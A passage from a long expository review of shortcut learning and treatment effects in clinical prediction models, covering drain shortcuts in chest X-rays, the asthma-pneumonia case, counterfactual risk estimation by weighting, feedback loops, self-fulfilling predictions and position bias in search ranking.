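On the X-rays, distance correlation did little on its own but worked well with balancing, possibly because of the correlation between sex and effusion. If the two agree in 95% of the training images, features that predict effusion well cannot be independent of features that predict sex well, so the penalty works against the prediction task. Balancing removes the correlation and therefore the conflict. This explanation is incomplete, however, since the mutual information method did well without balancing.

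Maximum mean discrepancy did worst among the split methods. Müller and Berens suggest that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem is that it compares the distributions of the two parts, which can be the same even when the parts are completely dependent, as when one is a copy of the other.

A model can also score well while its disease features still contain the shortcut. A simple classifier predicted the patient's sex from the features for effusion with 85% accuracy after ordinary training and 67% after balancing. With distance correlation and balancing together, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

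All of these methods need shortcut labels for the training images, but not for the images the model sees in use. Most of the methods added little training time. On the X-rays, ordinary training took 6 minutes, distance correlation with balancing took 3, and mutual information took 52. On the digits, ordinary training took about a minute and mutual information took more than eight hours.

In the table, removing a shortcut does not appear to reduce accuracy and may even improve it, but none of the three test sets kept the 95% agreement between shortcut and label found in the training data. The results therefore don't measure how much performance a model loses by giving up a shortcut that still works. The benefits also depended on the strength of the shortcut. For digits, the methods helped substantially only when the agreement exceeded 85%, while for the X-rays several of them helped at 70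 to 85%.

The benchmark is limited as evidence about traces of treatment. Its shortcuts were sex, stroke thickness and an artificial filter, none of which results from a doctor's decision about the patient. Each dataset also had only one known shortcut, whereas an intensive care X-ray may show several at once, such as a drain, cables and a patient lying down.

### Recalibrating by group

Kina and Petersen treat the drain shortcut as a calibration problem. If collapsed lungs are common among patients with drains and rare among the rest, a well-calibrated model gives the first group higher scores. Those scores become misleading when the model is used on patients among whom drains no longer help predict collapsed lungs. To correct this, they adjust the scores in each group as if collapsed lungs were equally common in both.

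The adjustment works on odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. If π is the share of collapsed lungs in a patient's group and π* is the common share chosen for both groups, then:

new odds = old odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose that 75% of drained patients and 25% of undrained patients in the training data have a collapsed lung. A drained patient with a score of 0.75 is average for that group, while an undrained patient with a score of 0.50 has odds three times as high as their group's average. If the scores are adjusted to assume a share of 50% in both groups, the drained patient's score becomes 0.50 and the undrained patient's becomes 0.75. The undrained patient now ranks higher because the lung itself shows more evidence of a collapse.

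In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group on validation images, weighted to make collapsed lungs equally common in both. The network itself doesn't change. The results for the easy and hard comparisons were:

| Model | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
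| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

A program that had learned only to detect drains would have scored 0.5 in both comparisons. The DenseNet scored 0.73, so it must also have learned something about the lung, but its response to drains had obscured this. Kina and Petersen conclude that such networks still contain the useful features and that the final classifier is the main problem.

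The table also shows that the correction made every model worse in the easy comparison. That is a loss for a hospital where drains still predict collapsed lungs and everyone is content for models to rely on them. Both foundation models ended up doing better in the hard comparison than in the easy one, which may mean the correction went too far and now favours patients without drains.

Kina and Petersen also tested a version that acts during training. It penalises any difference in average score between patients with and without a drain, separately for those with a collapsed lung and those without. It does not require scores to be unrelated to drains overall, which a good detector of collapsed lungs could hardly achieve in these data. With this version, MedImageInsight reached 0.77 in the easy comparison and 0.89 in the hard one, slightly better than with recalibration.

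The 100 test images were split evenly among the four combinations of drain and collapse, so each AUROC compares 25 patients with 25 others. A value of 0.73 therefore has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. The jump from 0.23 to 0.73 is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the better methods could easily change on another test set. The researchers also obtained most of their CheXpert drain labels from a classifier with an AUROC of 0.84 and kept only the images on which it was most confident, so mistakes about whether a drain is present would probably be more common in a hospital.

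Such errors matter because recalibration, unlike the other remedies, requires the drain status of each new patient. The version applied during training requires it only for the training images.

Recalibration also normally leaves the AUROC unchanged among patients without drains, where performance matters most, because the correction curve preserves the order of scores within a group. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the model would rank patients exactly as before. Recalibration could correct the average risk predicted by the drain-only detector described earlier, but every arrival would still get the same score. Kina and Petersen do not report results for undrained patients alone, so it is unclear how well their models would do on them.

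The alert thresholds that Rudolph and colleagues tested show the same limitation. The team set separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients, lowering each until a further 1% gain in sensitivity would have required more than 1% in additional alerts. For collapsed lungs in outpatients, the new threshold raised the share of X-rays with an alert from 4.6% to 20.4%. In a sample of 200 outpatient X-rays, specificity fell from 96% to 74% while sensitivity stayed at 80%, a figure based on only about five patients with a collapsed lung.

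## Treatment that changes the predicted outcome

Treatment can change a later outcome such as death, so effective care can make a dangerous condition look safe in the records. Later treatment does not change whether a collapsed lung was already visible on an X-ray.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case comes from a 1990s American project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They hoped to identify as many patients as possible who could safely be treated at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. A related paper, *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, explains that such a model should very rarely suggest home treatment for someone who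 needs hospital care.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that learned human-readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used this rule to decide who could go home would have withheld from patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

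The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they couldn't tell whether it had learned similar patterns about other patients, such as pregnant women. Logistic regression had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

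Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same 14,199 patients, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but it rests on doctors' judgment. None of the 46 variables that Cooper and colleagues list records treatment; they cover medical history, examination, laboratory results and X-ray findings. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk summary, says only that the explanation is probably right. It adds that people with asthma may watch their breathing more closely and see a doctor sooner.

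Asthma is a fact about the patient rather than a process feature like a drain or a test order, but it became a shortcut because it predicted how hospitals would treat the patient.

### How the safer-looking group can be at greater risk

An invented example shows how the order of two groups can reverse. Suppose 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma and 1,000 do not, and hospitals send 90% of the asthma patients to intensive care but only 10% of the others:

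| | Patients | Expected deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Asthma, no intensive care | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All with asthma | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |
| No asthma, intensive care | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| No asthma, no intensive care | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| All without asthma | 1,000 | 92.5 | 9.25% |

Suppose for now that chance alone decides who in each group gets intensive care. Asthma then doubles the risk of death both with and without intensive care, yet asthma patients have lower overall mortality.

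A group's observed mortality is r(1 − eq), where r is its risk without treatment, e is the fraction by which treatment cuts that risk, and q is the share of the group that gets treated. In this example, intensive care cuts the risk by three quarters in both groups, so the asthma patients' mortality is 0.20 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.9) = 6.5%. If fewer than about 72% of them got intensive care, they would again appear to be the higher-risk group.

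A weaker treatment is less likely to reverse which group appears to be at higher risk. If treatment cuts the higher-risk group's risk by a quarter, the order reverses only if that group's untreated risk is less than a third above the other group's. Even without reversing the order, treatment can make the gap between the groups look much smaller than it would be without treatment.

### Two kinds of risk

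Let Y = 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, let X be the model's inputs, and let A be the treatment the patient gets. Risk under observed care, which reflects the treatment that similar patients usually get, is then:

P(Y = 1 | X)

*Risk under a stated treatment* is the probability of death if everyone with these inputs received one specified treatment, a, which can also be no treatment:

P(Yᵃ = 1 | X)

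Here Yᵃ is the outcome the patient would have under treatment a. For an asthma patient in the example, the risk is 6.5% under observed care, 20% without intensive care and 5% with it. The 6.5% is a weighted average of the other two (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%).

A doctor deciding whether an asthma patient needs intensive care has to compare 20% with 5%. A hospital estimating how many of its asthma patients will die if nothing changes needs the 6.5%. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out that clinicians who offer treatment to people with high scores implicitly assume the score is the risk without treatment. Often it isn't, because some people in the training data started treatment between the prediction and the outcome.

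One example is QRISK3, an algorithm that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) explain that QRISK3's developers used data from people who were not taking statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) at the start, but ignored statins prescribed later. A doctor who reads the score as the risk without statins will therefore underestimate that risk and may treat too few people.

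van Geloven and colleagues calculated several kinds of risk for 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on the most common form of dialysis in hospital, in which a machine filters the blood, the answers over ten years were:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is death if nobody gets a transplant? | 59–62% |
| How likely is death if transplants continue as before? | 43% |
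| How likely is death before a transplant? | 34% |
| How likely is the patient to be alive without a transplant? | 5% |

Only the top row gives a risk under a stated treatment. That figure is a range because the researchers estimated it in four ways. The figures in the other rows depend on how many kidneys are available and who gets them. The model used only age and type of dialysis, and van Geloven and colleagues don't intend it for use with patients.

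It is often unclear which risk a published model predicts. The same paper discusses 16 models of death on dialysis. Five stopped following patients at transplantation, with no explanation of how this affected the meaning of the predicted risk. Three counted deaths after a transplant, three excluded patients who later had one, and five were published without saying how transplants were handled.

### Weighting the patients who went without treatment

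Nobody can observe how a patient who went to intensive care would have done without it. Researchers have to estimate this from similar patients who didn't go. One common method, inverse-probability weighting, has four steps:

1. Estimate each patient's probability of going without intensive care, using everything that influenced the decision. In the example, this is 10% for asthma patients and 90% for the others.
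2. Set aside the patients who got intensive care.
3. Give each remaining patient a weight of one divided by the probability from step 1. An asthma patient gets a weight of 10 and any other patient a weight of 1.11.
4. Calculate the risks, or train the model, on the weighted patients.

The 100 untreated asthma patients, 20 of whom died, now count as 1,000 patients with 200 deaths, a risk of 20%. The 900 untreated patients without asthma, 90 of whom died, count as 1,000 with 100 deaths, a risk of 10%, so the patients with asthma again have the higher risk.

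So far, weighting has done nothing that simple division couldn't, since 20 deaths among 100 patients is 20% anyway. It becomes necessary when doctors' decisions depended on something that the model won't use. Drop the assumption that chance decided, and suppose that doctors were more likely to send very breathless patients to intensive care. The totals for untreated asthma patients are the same as before, 100 patients and 20 deaths:

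| Asthma patients | Total | No intensive care | Deaths among these | Weight | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very breathless | 500 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Less breathless | 500 | 90 | 15 | 5.56 | 83 |

After weighting, there are again 1,000 patients, but 333 of them die, so the risk without intensive care is 33%. The unweighted figure of 20% was too low because the patients who did not get intensive care were mostly those least likely to die.

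Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, give the general formula. With L for the reasons for treatment that are not among the model's inputs X,

P(Yᵃ = 1 | X) = E[ 1(A = a) × Y / P(A = a | X, L) | X ]

where E is an average over patients and 1(A = a) equals 1 for patients who got treatment a and 0 for everyone else. The training data must contain L, but the finished model doesn't need it. A hospital could therefore use breathlessness to calculate the weights and still deploy a model that asks only about asthma.

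Another method is to predict the outcome from X and L among the untreated patients and average the predictions over everyone with the same X. In the example, the predictions are 50% for the very breathless and 16.7% for the rest, and their average is also 33%.

When treatment can start at any time, researchers stop counting a patient's follow-up when treatment begins and update the weights of untreated patients over time. If a patient had a 90% chance of remaining untreated in each of three years, the chance of remaining untreated throughout is 0.9³ = 73%, and the weight is 1/0.73 = 1.37. The yearly chances have to reflect the patient's latest measurements, because doctors use those to decide whether to start treatment.

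### How the assumptions fail

Weighting gives the right answer only if the data contain every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. If the hospital's records left out breathlessness, every untreated asthma patient would get a weight of 10 and the estimate would be 20% instead of 33%. Nothing in the records would reveal the mistake. Van Geloven and colleagues say a developer can check such an assumption only with the people who made the treatment decisions.

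Weighting also requires some untreated patients of every kind. If every asthma patient had gone to intensive care, there would be no untreated asthma patients to weight. Having very few is nearly as bad. In the table above, the five deaths among ten very breathless patients count as 250, so one more or one fewer death would change the estimate for all asthma patients by five percentage points.

The pneumonia data fail this requirement completely for deciding who could stay at home, which was the project's aim. Every patient in the database was in hospital, and even the inputs came from the first 48 hours there, so no weighting of the data can give the risk of home treatment. Cooper and colleagues wrote that the predictions would need careful validation, preferably in randomized trials.

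Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, suggest removing cases in which the decision is nearly certain, since nobody needs a risk score for them. This is sensible if current practice is right about those cases. But a project to find patients whom hospitals admit unnecessarily needs the very cases this would remove.

The treatment must also be clearly defined. "No intensive care" could mean staying on an ordinary ward or being sent home with a prescription, and the risks would differ. If asthma patients also arrive sooner, their low mortality results from early arrival, close attention and intensive care together, and a model can't isolate the effect of intensive care. One patient's treatment must also not affect another patient's outcome, an assumption that is doubtful when two patients need the last intensive-care bed.

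### Dropping or adding a variable

Deleting asthma from the inputs, which Caruana and colleagues mention as a possible repair, would only partly correct the error in the original example. A model without asthma would give all 2,000 patients their average mortality of 7.9%. For asthma patients, that is closer to the truth than 6.5%, but still far below the 20% they would face without intensive care.

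Deleting the asthma feature may not remove its influence, because the pneumonia data also recorded wheezing and the number of diseases each patient had, a count that included asthma. The same distortion may affect chronic lung disease, chest pain and any other condition that leads to faster or better care.

Caruana and colleagues also suggest that experts redraw the asthma term by hand so that it raises the risk. This corrects the direction of the effect, but doctors who know that asthma is dangerous may not know whether it multiplies the risk by 1.2 or by 2. Another repair is to record every asthma patient as having died. This would teach a network to send them all to hospital, but its output would no longer be a probability of death.

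Adding treatment as an input can also give wrong predictions. A developer could train the model on asthma and intensive care, then set intensive care to "no" for every new patient. In the example above with breathless patients, this model would predict 20% for asthma without intensive care, when the true figure is 33%. Like weighting, this method requires a complete list of the reasons for treatment. Treatment that starts after the prediction is even harder to handle this way, because its timing also depends on measurements not yet available when the model runs.

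Coston and colleagues added the treatment to an ordinary model on simulated data and found that the model did not properly account for the treatment's effects. The data included all the reasons for treatment, so missing information can't explain the failure.

The project's pneumonia models did not include treatment as an input. Treatment influenced them by affecting which patients died in the training data, and developers can't remove that influence by editing the inputs.

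### Accuracy under a stated treatment

Testing has the same difficulty as training. Take a model for the original example whose only input is asthma and which predicts 6.5% for patients with it and 9.25% for the rest. It can be tested in three ways:

| Patients in the test | Actual mortality | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with outcomes as recorded | 7.9% | 0.55 |
| Only those without intensive care | 11% | 0.45 |
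| Those without intensive care, weighted | 15% | 0.40 |

On the recorded outcomes, the model is perfectly calibrated and ranks patients slightly better than chance. If nobody got intensive care, it would rank patients worse than chance, and mortality would be almost twice what it predicts. Testing only on patients who didn't get intensive care reveals just part of the problem, because 90% of those patients don't have asthma, compared with half of all patients.

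Weighted tests use the same weights as weighted training. To measure squared error, for instance, a researcher multiplies each untreated patient's error by that patient's weight. For the AUROC, each pair of patients counts in proportion to the product of their two weights. Boyer and colleagues show that these measures can be valid even if the model being tested is bad.

They also simulated a choice between an ordinary regression that ignored treatment and a weighted regression, both meant to predict risk without treatment. On the recorded outcomes, the ordinary model seemed better, with a mean squared error of 2.9 against 5.5 for the weighted model. If no one had been treated, the ordinary model's error would have been 3.6 and the weighted model's 1.0, so a developer who relied on the usual test against recorded outcomes would have picked the wrong model.

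The weights come from a model of who gets treated, and that model can be wrong too. Researchers therefore often combine it with a model of the outcome. The result, called a doubly robust estimate, is accurate in large samples if either model is right. In another simulation by Boyer and colleagues, the true AUROC without treatment was 0.784. Recorded outcomes gave an estimate of 0.742, weighting with a faulty treatment model gave 0.762, and a doubly robust estimate with the same faulty model gave 0.782.

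### Results from child welfare and liver transplants

Coston and colleagues applied these ideas to more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decided which calls to investigate. The researchers trained two models to predict whether somebody would report the child again within six months. An investigation could prevent another report by getting help to the family. They trained one model on all the calls and the other only on calls that staff had not investigated, so that the second would estimate the risk without an investigation.

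The ordinary model looked better on recorded outcomes, but the other model did better on the doubly robust test, which showed that the ordinary model underestimated how high the risk would be without an investigation. The researchers then checked both models against social workers' later decisions. If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, about the share that staff selected, the ordinary model would have caught just over half of the children whom social workers later placed outside the home, and the other model would have caught 73%. The AUROC for predicting placement was 0.48 for the ordinary model and 0.62 for the other.

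The placement figures are useful because they don't depend on the weights. However, social workers decide on placement, so the check assumes that they judge risk well. The doubly robust test isn't fully independent either, because it used the second model's own predictions as its outcome model. If the estimates of who gets investigated were poor, the test would tend to favour that model.

Liver transplants show why accuracy may need a separate test for each treatment. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, used the records of 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list between 2014 and 2019. They predicted who would die, or leave the list because their health had worsened, within three years:

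| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed risk divided by predicted risk | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| C-index | 0.749 | 0.561 |

The c-index is a version of the AUROC for the order in which events happen. "Observed" here means estimated by weighting, since nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. The average predicted risks were close to correct both with and without a transplant. The models ranked patients reasonably well by their risk without a transplant, but little better than chance by their risk with one.

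This matters for deciding who gets a liver, because the figures give some support to identifying the patients who will do worst without a transplant, but much less to identifying those who will do badly even with one. The two average risks may also not be fully comparable, since a person who has had a transplant is normally no longer on the list and can't leave it because of worsening health.

Keogh and van Geloven also ran simulations in which the assumptions did not hold. The weighted measures were then biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than an unweighted test on only the patients who had followed the stated treatment.

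A model designed to predict risk without treatment can have a similar AUROC to an ordinary model. Boyer and colleagues compared an ordinary model of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease with one designed to predict the risk without statins, using data on 4,149 people from an American study. On recorded outcomes, the AUROCs were 0.710 for the ordinary model and 0.708 for the other. For a population without statins, the doubly robust estimates were 0.740 and 0.751, each with a standard error of 0.023. However, the ordinary model generally underestimated the risk without statins. Three methods of estimating the second model's AUROC in that population also gave different results: 0.727, 0.751 and 0.778. These should have agreed apart from chance, so the researchers concluded that at least one of the models used to produce the estimates was probably wrong.

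*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tests models of risk without statins in another way. For each person who started a statin, it adjusts the later risk to what it would have been without the drug and calculates a new survival time. Researchers can then apply standard accuracy measures to everyone. The result depends on how well they know the effect of statins, which Sperrin and colleagues note can be estimated from clinical trials. The paper also distinguishes models that predict risk if a person stays untreated from models that predict risk if doctors "do nothing". Each kind of model needs its own set of survival times, so a developer has to define carefully what "no treatment" means.

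*Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) evaluates a new treatment using predictions of what would have happened under a specified alternative. In radiotherapy, researchers train a model on patients treated before a new technology arrived, then predict how often patients who received the technology would have had complications under the old treatment. If the model predicts complications in 30% of these patients but only 20% have them, the new treatment seems to have prevented a third of the complications. But if the model overestimates these patients' risk by five percentage points, half of the apparent benefit comes from that error. The paper therefore requires the model to predict well in the relevant groups of patients.

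### The case for risk under observed care

Estimating risk under observed care requires no assumptions about why people were treated, and developers can check the estimates directly against what happened. Patients may also want to know this risk. The dialysis patient who asks about the next ten years probably wants to hear the 43%, which allows for the chance of a transplant, as well as the 59–62% that would apply without transplants.

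Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend non-causal prediction models against an article claiming that they may be futile or even harmful. They call this conclusion "overstated and misleading" because a clinical prediction model aims to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, not to show whether changing a risk factor would change it. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, agree that ordinary predictions are acceptable for many purposes, but add that decisions about care often call for predictions of what would happen under a particular intervention.

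Ordinary predictions also assume that treatment will continue as before. *From algorithms to action* argues that accurate predictions are therefore not necessarily useful for choosing treatments. In the pneumonia example, if a hospital sent only half of its asthma patients to intensive care, 12.5% of all its asthma patients would die, nearly twice the predicted 6.5%, even if its patients and intensive care were identical to those in the training data. The model's own advice can cause such a change in treatment.

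van Geloven and colleagues call the assumption of unchanged treatment very strong and note that nobody can test it in advance. A hospital can at least compare its treatment rates with those in the training data and watch whether the predictions stay accurate. It can't do the same for the risk without treatment if it treats nearly everyone. Yang and colleagues accept predictions under observed care as long as developers label them as such, and they ask for causal or comparative studies of what an action would achieve. The asthma rule would have passed the first of these requirements with a correct label, but a doctor deciding whom to send home would still have had no use for it.

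## Deployed systems that shape their own later data

In the pneumonia records, doctors had decided without a model which patients to send to intensive care. Once a hospital starts using a model, the scores also influence such decisions, and the results enter the records that developers later use to test or retrain the model, creating a *feedback loop*.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. With invented numbers, the loop has five steps:

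1. Score: the model gives 100 patients a risk of 40% and flags them. It gives another 100 patients a risk of 10%.
2. Action: staff give the flagged patients fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid.
3. Changed outcome: only 15 of the flagged patients develop low blood pressure, instead of 40.
4. New record: the database now holds 100 patients with alarming measurements, 85 of whom never had the predicted event.
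5. Re-evaluation or retraining: an analyst compares the scores with these outcomes, or a developer trains the next version on them.

The re-evaluation counts the 25 patients helped by the warnings as false alarms, which makes the model look much worse than it is. Its measured positive predictive value drops from 40% to 15%, and its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.56.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, warned that people's responses to predictions can change the data, including how often the outcome occurs. The better those responses work, the less accurate the model appears, so a hospital that judges models by accuracy might switch off its most useful one.

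Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently staff follow a model's recommendations. If accuracy fell even though staff ignored the alerts, the alerts can't have caused the fall. If staff followed them, the fall may be a sign of success, or it may mean that the model was poor and staff trusted it anyway.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

A pessimistic prediction can have the opposite effect. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. ECMO might improve enough to save them, but the hospital would not find out, because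 none of them receive it.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyse a similar case. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating patients with a poor prognosis. Those are the patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

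Suppose that radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and does nothing for slow-growing ones:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the two groups have moved further apart.

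van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. If treatment never makes survival less likely, and doctors now treat only patients with a good prognosis, the AUROC always stays the same or rises. This holds however accurate the model was on the old records. In numerical experiments with moderate treatment effects, the AUROC could rise by more than 0.1 while patients came to harm.

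Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so the direction of the AUROC shows whether that group did better or worse:

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
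| Nobody | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the top row, and the low-blood-pressure example is in the bottom row.

This is a problem for monitoring rules that treat any loss of accuracy as a failure. For instance, *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* proposes testing a model of reoffending in a randomized trial, then withdrawing it immediately if its performance later dips. But its measured accuracy could dip because the forecasts help to prevent crimes.

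van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the poor results of the first Epic sepsis model could also be open to this reading. That seems unlikely to explain much, given the earlier finding that the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

A calibration check would have revealed the harm from the radiotherapy policy, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if its use changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment had no effect. They conclude that a model that stays well calibrated in this way is useless for treatment decisions.

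The proof relies on each score belonging to a single kind of patient. If several kinds share a score, gains for one kind could cancel losses for another and leave calibration unchanged. Retraining also removes the evidence, because the next version would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and be well calibrated again.

### Retraining on altered records

Retraining is a common remedy when a model becomes less accurate. In the low-blood-pressure example, a model retrained on the new records would give the flagged patients a risk of 15%. If the ward flags only patients above 30%, the warnings and early treatment stop. Forty in a hundred of these patients then develop low blood pressure again, and the next retraining brings the warnings back.

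Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated such effects using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often staff acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked. Sensitivity stayed fixed at 90%, so a less accurate model produced more false alarms:

| Scenario | Loss of performance |
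|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once after use | 9% to 39% specificity |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | 8% to 15% specificity |
| Using both models at the same time | 1% to 28% effective accuracy for each |

The middle row shows that a model can also distort other models' data, which Vaid calls a "model-eat-model world". A warning that prevents kidney injury may also prevent a death, and the records then pair signs of serious illness with survival. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that when two models run together, acting on one makes the other's prediction out of date. Staff would need to take fresh measurements before using the other model, which can be expensive or impractical.

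Vaid and colleagues found no model-updating method that worked in every case, and they suggest that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. The ranges in their simulation are wide because they cover different assumptions about treatment and staff behaviour, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulation shows that retraining can do serious damage, but not how often it does so in practice.

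*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, or looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis. This would slow the loop in the ECMO example, but the model would depend on increasingly old records that predate any improvement in ECMO.

### Stable models and useful models

Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical account of this problem in 2020 and called it *performative prediction*. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the deployed model. If θ stands for the model, its data come from D(θ), and there are two ways to define a good model:

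- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower error on D(θ), the data that this model produces. Retraining on those data therefore leaves it unchanged.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on its own data is lower than any other model's error on the data that *that* model would produce.

The ECMO example shows how these can differ from each other and from what a hospital wants. Suppose that 30% of a group of patients survive with ECMO and 2% without it. Before the model, doctors gave ECMO to a quarter of them, so 9% survived overall. A model trained on those records predicts 9%, which is below the hospital's threshold of 10%. Nobody in the group gets ECMO any more, survival falls to 2%, and the retrained model predicts 2%. It stays there, although a second stable prediction exists:

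| Predicted survival | Who gets ECMO | Actual survival | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nobody | 2% | 0.02 |
| 30% | Everyone | 30% | 0.21 |

Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, and retraining would change neither. The prediction of 2% is also performatively optimal for squared error, because outcomes are easy to predict when almost everyone dies. A hospital that wants to save lives should prefer the 30% prediction, under which 28 more of every 100 patients survive. A developer could make the 30% prediction optimal by counting deaths in the measure of error. The low-blood-pressure example has no stable prediction, since predicting a risk above 30% leads to treatment that lowers the actual risk to 15%, and any lower prediction brings the actual risk back to 40%.

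*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can satisfy a demanding form of calibration after deployment and still have the highest possible error on the data it helps to produce.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to treating this feedback as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium. It argues that every applied model changes what it predicts, so institutions should stay continuously involved. The ECMO example supports the objection, because retraining settles at 2% and nothing in the new data would prompt anyone to reconsider.

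### Clicks and the position of an item

Search engines and online shops learn from clicks, which depend on both where an item appeared and whether people wanted it. An item's position is a process feature, since it records what the earlier ranking system did. Position becomes a shortcut when a model has to rank items that don't yet have one.

A common way to separate the two influences is the *examination model*. It assumes that people click on an item if they look at it and find it relevant, and that the chance of looking depends only on its position, or rank:

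P(click) = P(examined | rank) × P(relevant | item, search)

Suppose that a shop's search page shows item A first and item B fifth:

| | Chance that a user looks | Share of users who find it relevant | Clicks per 1,000 searches | Clicks ÷ chance of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ranked first | 80% | 30% | 240 | 300 |
| B, ranked fifth | 20% | 60% | 120 | 600 |

An item A that is ranked at the top may get twice as many clicks as item B, even though twice as many people want B. A model trained on the raw clicks keeps A at the top, where it continues to collect more clicks. Removing position from the model's inputs doesn't prevent this, because the clicks it learns from depend on position. The model can also infer position from anything the old ranking used, such as past sales.

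The last column corrects for position with the inverse-probability weighting described earlier, using the chance that a user looks, or *propensity*, as the probability. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses this correction to weight individual clicks during training. The resulting estimate of a ranking's error is unbiased if the examination model is right and users have some chance of looking at every rank. The examination model would be wrong if, for instance, a striking photograph drew attention to an item low on the page.

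The site also has to know the propensities, which it can estimate by showing the same item at different ranks. If A gets clicks in 24% of searches at the top and 6% in fifth place, users are four times as likely to look at the top item as at the fifth. These ratios are enough to compare items.

Aslanyan and Porwal (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, tested two versions of this correction on eBay's search. Both clearly outperformed an uncorrected model on offline measures, but these don't show what customers would have done with the new rankings. Aslanyan and Porwal also point out that users can click only on items they have been shown. Weighting can't correct for this.

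Another practice is to give the model each item's position during training, then use the same position for every item at prediction. In the example, if both items were set to first place, a model that had learned the effect of position correctly would predict clicks on A in 24% of searches and on B in 48%, so it would rank B higher.

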